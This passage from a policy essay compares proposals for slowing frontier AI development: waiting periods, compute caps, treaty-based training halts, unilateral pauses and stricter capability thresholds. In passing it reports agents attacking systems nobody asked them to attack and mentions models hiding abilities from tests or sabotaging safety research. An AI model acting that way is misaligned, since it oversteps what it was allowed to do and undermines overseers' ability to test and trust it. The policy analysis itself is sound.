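A jump could also begin on tests where models now score zero. No model has solved any of Irregular's elite tasks or designed an evaluation that METR's staff found useful. Models may be improving steadily towards both or hardly at all, and a score of zero can't show which. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 were similarly close to zero in March.

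## Waiting periods, compute caps and halts set in advance

A company that relies on tests may get no warning if a model's abilities jump or the model hides them. Several proposals, most from 2026, would slow AI development without waiting for a test result.

The first section listed five conditions that an if-then commitment needs: people can name the danger, tests reveal it, a threshold comes before it, capabilities do not jump past the buffer, and people have the time and will to respond. The table shows which conditions each design drops or relaxes, and what it assumes instead. The last three rows describe repairs to the if-then format.

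| Design | What it requires | Conditions it drops or eases | What it assumes instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | No use of a new model for AI research for a fixed time | Naming the danger, placing a threshold, no leaps | The danger comes through AI research, and people find it before the wait ends |
| Compute cap | A limit on the computing power that goes to making AI more capable | The first four | Less computing power means slower progress, and auditors can tell which work counts |
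| Halt before any trigger | No larger training runs after an agreed date | The first four | Existing models are safe enough to keep, and inspectors can find violations |
| Wider buffer | Action at a lower test score | Eases "no leaps" | Tests measure weaker forms of the ability |
| Forecast-based trigger | Action when people expect the danger | Tests need not show the ability yet | Forecasts are not far too slow |
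| Approval required by default | No progress without an accepted safety argument | Eases naming and testing, because doubt means stop | Somebody can judge the argument |

Every design still depends on developers and governments being willing to act. The first three also require them to act before anyone has shown them a dangerous model. This is harder politically than acting on a clear warning, but it removes the need to respond quickly.

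### Waiting periods

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that AI companies should slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time on alignment.

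In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei outlined a federal law that includes a waiting period. A company that trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. He wanted to distinguish routine uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data, from models that build their own successors without human involvement. In 2025, Davidson had already suggested limiting a company's speed.

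Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and may extend it, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The wait applies only to research meant to make future models more capable, so staff can still test a new model or use it for safety research in the meantime.

A waiting period deals with jumps better than a capability threshold does. If a model turns out to be far better than anyone predicted, the company still has to wait, and nobody needs to have identified the danger or designed the right test beforehand. Small steps are a bigger problem, because a company could update its model every week without any single update being "significantly" more capable, and so never have to wait.

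The length of the wait matters too. The invented company in the first section needed two months to read its test results and decide what to do. A 60-day wait would just about cover that, but a 14-day wait would not. A fixed wait also ends on schedule even if the results are still unclear.

### How much time a wait buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put these waits into its model of takeoff. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the median delays shown in the last two columns below, with wide uncertainty. The estimate for the longer wait is based on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

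The second column is a separate calculation based on METR's doubling time of 3.6 months for time horizons. It shows how much longer the newest model's horizon would be than the horizon of the model that researchers may use, if companies improved their models continuously.

| Wait | Newest model's horizon compared with the research model's | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
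|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 times | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | 1.5–1.8 times | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The total delay can still be longer than a single wait, because the company waits again after each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same takeoff model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

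None of these figures comes close to the year or two that Amodei hoped for. An agency could close some of the gap by lengthening the wait. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) had suggested that companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. At METR's doubling time, the newest model's horizon would be nearly six times as long as the research model's. A longer lag would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its successor.

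Olle Häggström, a critic who wants AI companies to stop, made a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposed that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point of no return, so six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days. He called this total optimistic because it assumes that nothing improves during the waits. The delays in the takeoff model are less than half as long, which supports his view.

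His main objection does not depend on the number. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe choice is to stop. He also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. His argument for stopping is strong if the danger is as close and as likely as he thinks. Someone who expects the next few models to be safe would see a short wait as easy practice for a longer one. Lifland, who also wants a pause, values the short wait partly as practice.

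Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January to improve the models' alignment and the security of their weights. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But because the company's other research continues, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in Lifland's model, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low.

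Someone has to check which models researchers use, and what for, to enforce a waiting period. Amodei's proposed law would also give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which should make such checks possible. A company that waited would give up something valuable, since according to Constantin, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for Gemini's latest leap the day before his essay appeared. Amodei wants most of the law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz agrees, but considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

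A waiting period also does not prevent anyone from stealing a new model's weights, or the model from misbehaving in other work inside the company.

### Capping the computing power for research

A compute cap applies from a fixed date, whatever the latest model can do. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose one in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a paper for the AI Futures Project. Each company would log all its computing work, sort it by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. Any work that makes AI more capable counts as capability research, even if it also makes AI safer, and so does customer use that feeds back into training.

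In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64 percent of its computing power on capability research and 19 percent on serving customers. A cap on capability research would move most of that 64 percent to customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They doubt that a year is enough to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the time to negotiate something more durable. They also have little confidence in any particular detail of the plan.

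Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, offers a way to check the size of that estimate. In Gan's economic model, research speeds up with the square root of the computing power it gets, so at any given level of AI ability

new pace = old pace × √(new share ÷ old share)

Cutting the share from 64 to 15 percent therefore cuts the pace to 48 percent of what it was. Suppose takeoff would last 18 months without the cap and computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's main scenario. By this formula, the cap would add about nine months. That is close to Larsen and Dean's figure, though a different relationship between computing power and progress would change both figures.

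A cap needs no threshold and no test, but it depends on progress being limited by computing power. A new algorithm could still produce a jump within the 15 percent. The jump would probably be smaller or come later than without the cap, because the company couldn't run as many experiments, but nobody would have to stop when it happened.

Enforcement depends on distinguishing capability research from other work, and Larsen and Dean admit that there are many borderline cases. In August, Lifland and colleagues had suggested a way around this problem. Companies would use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety work whose code and results they publish. Auditors would not have to judge whether the work was really about safety. A company would gain little from passing off capability research as safety work, because its competitors could read the results.

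*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends a hard cap on research computing for risks that could appear suddenly, such as misalignment, and a progressive tax below the cap for harms that grow gradually and give society time to adapt. A limit on individual training runs would make evasion harder. The proposal is one of the few that treat sudden and gradual dangers differently instead of assuming one or the other.

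Gan's model also implies that slowing down can add risk. Some risk builds up each month that a dangerous AI model is in use, and some comes from each step up in ability. Slower progress doesn't change the risk from each step, but it leaves more months for the other risk to build up. Slowing down therefore helps only if people learn enough about safety in the extra time.

In one of Gan's scenarios, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers it to 51 percent. Customers lose services worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received during takeoff. Cutting capability research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point, which weakens the case for a cap. But when research uses more than about 64 percent of a company's computing power, it becomes better to take the extra computing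 for safety from research than from customers. Gan notes that at least 73 percent of one leading company's spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its accounts. The scenario's percentages come from assumed risks and are not forecasts.

### Caps or safety cases

Amodei's second essay is less favourable to caps. Lifland reports that Amodei sees more promise in blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security. This would be an if-then rule enforced by the government.

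In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) explains why the AI Futures Project disagrees. Under the kind of rule Westover criticises, a company must argue convincingly before deploying a model that the model will not cause harm or escape control. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns.

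Westover's first objection is about timing. Even a driver who knows exactly where a cliff is should not wait until the last moment to brake, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. A rule about deploying models also misses dangers such as the theft of research ideas from a company that has not built a dangerous model.

The second objection is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let the company continue. Westover expects that companies would carry on much as before, but with official approval. Anthropic's difficulty in interpreting its biology tests makes this worry credible, although the company chose the more cautious interpretation.

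The best argument for thresholds and safety cases is that they address the danger directly. A cap applies equally to safe and dangerous models, so a company gains nothing under it by choosing a safer method. Lifland and colleagues, from the same group as Westover, think the ideal system would be a maximum level of risk that independent assessors enforce. A company would then have a reason to use an algorithm that was ten times less efficient but safer, and could move faster when it had strong evidence of safety. Lifland and colleagues accept that such a system would take longer to prepare and be easier for an incompetent or malicious government to misuse.

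The choice is therefore partly about when to use each. A government could cap computing power now, while nobody can measure the risk well, and move to safety cases once the science improves. Their example of a limit is a 1 percent risk of an existential catastrophe per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would create a total risk of about 11 percent. Even the ideal system would therefore accept a lot of danger unless the limit were much lower.

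### Halts before any trigger

MIRI's researchers want to stop sooner. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It limits the total computation that anyone may use to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
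| 10^22 to 10^24 | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |

The ban starts at a hundredth of the computation threshold in California's bills. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation to train as the ban allows. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one at that scale.

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for acting before a model looks dangerous. Nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so a developer could train past that point by mistake. Once a model that can cause a catastrophe exists, governments also have to control how people run it, which is far more intrusive than controlling training. And the longer governments wait, the more chips they have to track.

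Limiting computation is not enough if algorithms keep improving. Historically, the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run at the limit would match one that today uses a hundred times as much computation. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. The draft therefore also restricts research on more capable general AI, while allowing specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

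To enforce the rules, governments would have to find existing AI chips. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers would help find banned research, which only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do. Countries that openly broke the rules would face sanctions at first, and other governments might eventually disrupt their projects.

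Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement the world would lose useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. They add that the political will for the agreement does not exist, and propose building up to it in stages.

The draft drops the first four conditions, but a halt that does not wait for a warning can still come too late. Scher and colleagues thought the draft would be sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective. They wanted to halt before anyone built AI that could substantially automate AI research. A year later, Anthropic declared that its research threshold had been crossed, partly because of what it expected from future models. If the models already in use can speed up research substantially, governments would need the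 intrusive controls on running them that Scher and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

The AI Futures Project's best-known alternative to a freeze is to slow development. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies publish all their AI research, which lets governments monitor development and enforce limits. Dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and they all scale up slowly together. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call this Plan A because they recommend it rather than predict it.

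Plan A relies on openness, whereas MIRI's draft relies on prohibition. Openness makes hidden progress less likely, but it removes much of a company's reward for doing research, and governments would have to trust that rivals had disclosed everything. For 2026, Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible, then try hard to negotiate an international deal, and resume only if China seems determined to race, developing AI as slowly as possible without losing to China.

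### A treaty that keeps the trigger

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed in late 2024, is closer to the if-then format. At least the United States and China would agree to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. National AI safety institutes would decide when AI had reached that point. The treaty would not affect current models or specialised systems, and a company could still develop a more general model if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, for instance, 0.002 percent a year.

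Countries could sign this treaty without naming a precise threshold, because the institutes would set one later. But the treaty still depends on tests revealing the danger, on AI reaching the threshold before it becomes dangerous, and on progress not jumping past the threshold. One early reader described the plan as racing to the brink and hoping to stop there. The treaty's designers partly share this worry. They note that another breakthrough like the transformer might make human-level AI possible after a few months of training, so they want the rules in place well beforehand.

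One advantage of a later halt is that safety researchers can study stronger models, and those models might do some of the research. In his first essay, Amodei wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because studying the weak models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level systems may not be able to solve the alignment problem quickly, and may not be trustworthy enough to work on it. If so, delaying a halt until AI can help more with safety research could mean relying on the systems the halt was meant to guard against.

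### One company stopping first

Agreements between countries take years to negotiate, so some people want a single company to pause first. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company such as OpenAI or Anthropic stop its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability research. Its staff would move to alignment and products. If others did not follow, the company would resume training.

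This reverses the usual order of an if-then commitment. The company stops first, and whether it starts again depends on a condition about what other companies and governments do. The plan therefore needs no capability threshold or model tests. It assumes instead that one company's sacrifice can change its competitors' behaviour, and that the company can recognise when it hasn't.

Scott Alexander argued against companies stopping unilaterally. In reply, Irving sees a practical advantage in a company pausing on its own terms, because it can define the pause around its existing teams and projects without first agreeing on a definition with everyone else. He also rejects the idea that companies must be easier to persuade if the promise is to pause only when others do. To keep that promise, they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions, which he thinks companies seldom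 do.

His own plan has a milder form of the same problem. The paused company must decide how long to wait for the others and what counts as joining in, and its investors will want the wait to be short. Verified disclosure of computing power would help, since competitors could at least see that the pause was real. Anthropic made a similar judgement when it dropped its own promise to pause, because it expected others to carry on. Amodei still rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to doubt that last point.

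Häggström thinks the pause should have no conditions. In his view, a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. The company would lose less under Irving's version, a few months at most if nobody follows. But rivals would also have less reason to follow, since they can wait for the pause to end.

### What stopping too much would cost

Some people oppose any halt because they doubt that AI development would recover. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that much of AI's progress comes from the momentum of investment, and that a pause would break that momentum and probably cause an AI winter, a long period with little funding or progress. On this view, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Amodei's reason to worry about delay is more personal, as his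 father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers a permanent stop unlikely because people will not forget about AI if it is so valuable. She compares someone who fears never restarting to a person on fire who does not want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She also thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little.

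Her argument is convincing to someone who expects a substantial chance of extinction. Someone who thinks the chance is close to zero would see even a temporary halt as giving up medicines and income for nothing. A halt without a trigger imposes those losses on everyone from the first day, whereas an if-then commitment would impose them only if a test indicated danger, correctly or not.

Whether governments could sustain a halt is a separate question. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, is fairly pessimistic, especially about international agreements. But he thinks political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that the specialised supply chain for AI chips gives governments a lot of leverage.

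### Repairs to the format

People who want to keep capability thresholds can try to make them safer. The simplest way is to widen the buffer. The buffer that a company needs is

required buffer = 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

The invented company with an 11-month response time needs a roughly 8-fold buffer if horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates. Allowing for the possible 2.3-fold error in measured horizons raises this to about 19-fold. If a model became dangerous when it could do tasks that take a person a working month (about 167 hours), the company would have to act when models could do tasks of about 9 hours. Leading models probably passed that level in early 2026, so the commitment would trigger almost at once, and the company would in effect have adopted a halt. If AI research is speeding up, the doubling time will fall and the buffer will have to grow again.

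Another fix is to act on a forecast. Anthropic's research threshold already allows this, and its declaration in November shows that a company can do it. But forecasters have mostly expected slower progress than occurred. If the invented company began its response when it expected the danger to arrive in 11 months, an error as large as the one in AISI's doubling time for cyber tasks would leave it only six and a half months.

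It could protect itself by planning for progress twice as fast as its best guess. It would then have nearly 13 months, which is enough. But if its best guess turned out to be right, it would have started 11 months earlier than it needed to. Acting on forecasts avoids the assumption that tests will reveal the danger in time, but it requires a judgement about how cautious to be, and people who disagree about AI risk will disagree about that too.

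The most demanding fix is to require approval by default, as some critics wanted in 2023. A company could not go ahead with a model until it had shown that the model was safe enough.

The difficulty is how much evidence approval would take. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety* points out that having an 80 percent chance of safety may be much easier than being very confident of it. To get from a 20 percent existential risk to 0.25 percent, one of the post's benchmarks, a company would need evidence about 100 times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. Even under very optimistic assumptions, by the post's estimate, a company could still need evidence 13 times as likely to appear if the model is safe. Earlier AI systems might produce some of this evidence, but the company would then have to show that those systems did not sabotage the work.

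Regulators who insisted on that standard would probably approve no dangerously capable model for years, and accepting less would require the kind of judgement that Westover distrusts. The 0.002 percent limit in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty is even stricter, so the treaty's exception for safe general models might rarely apply.

Amodei's proposed law would require a company to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block either step if the risk was unacceptable, but the company would not need approval by default. Unlike a check before public release, this would also cover dangers that begin inside the company. Lifland expects officials to face disputed judgement calls that no procedure can remove, but he supports the power to block because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.
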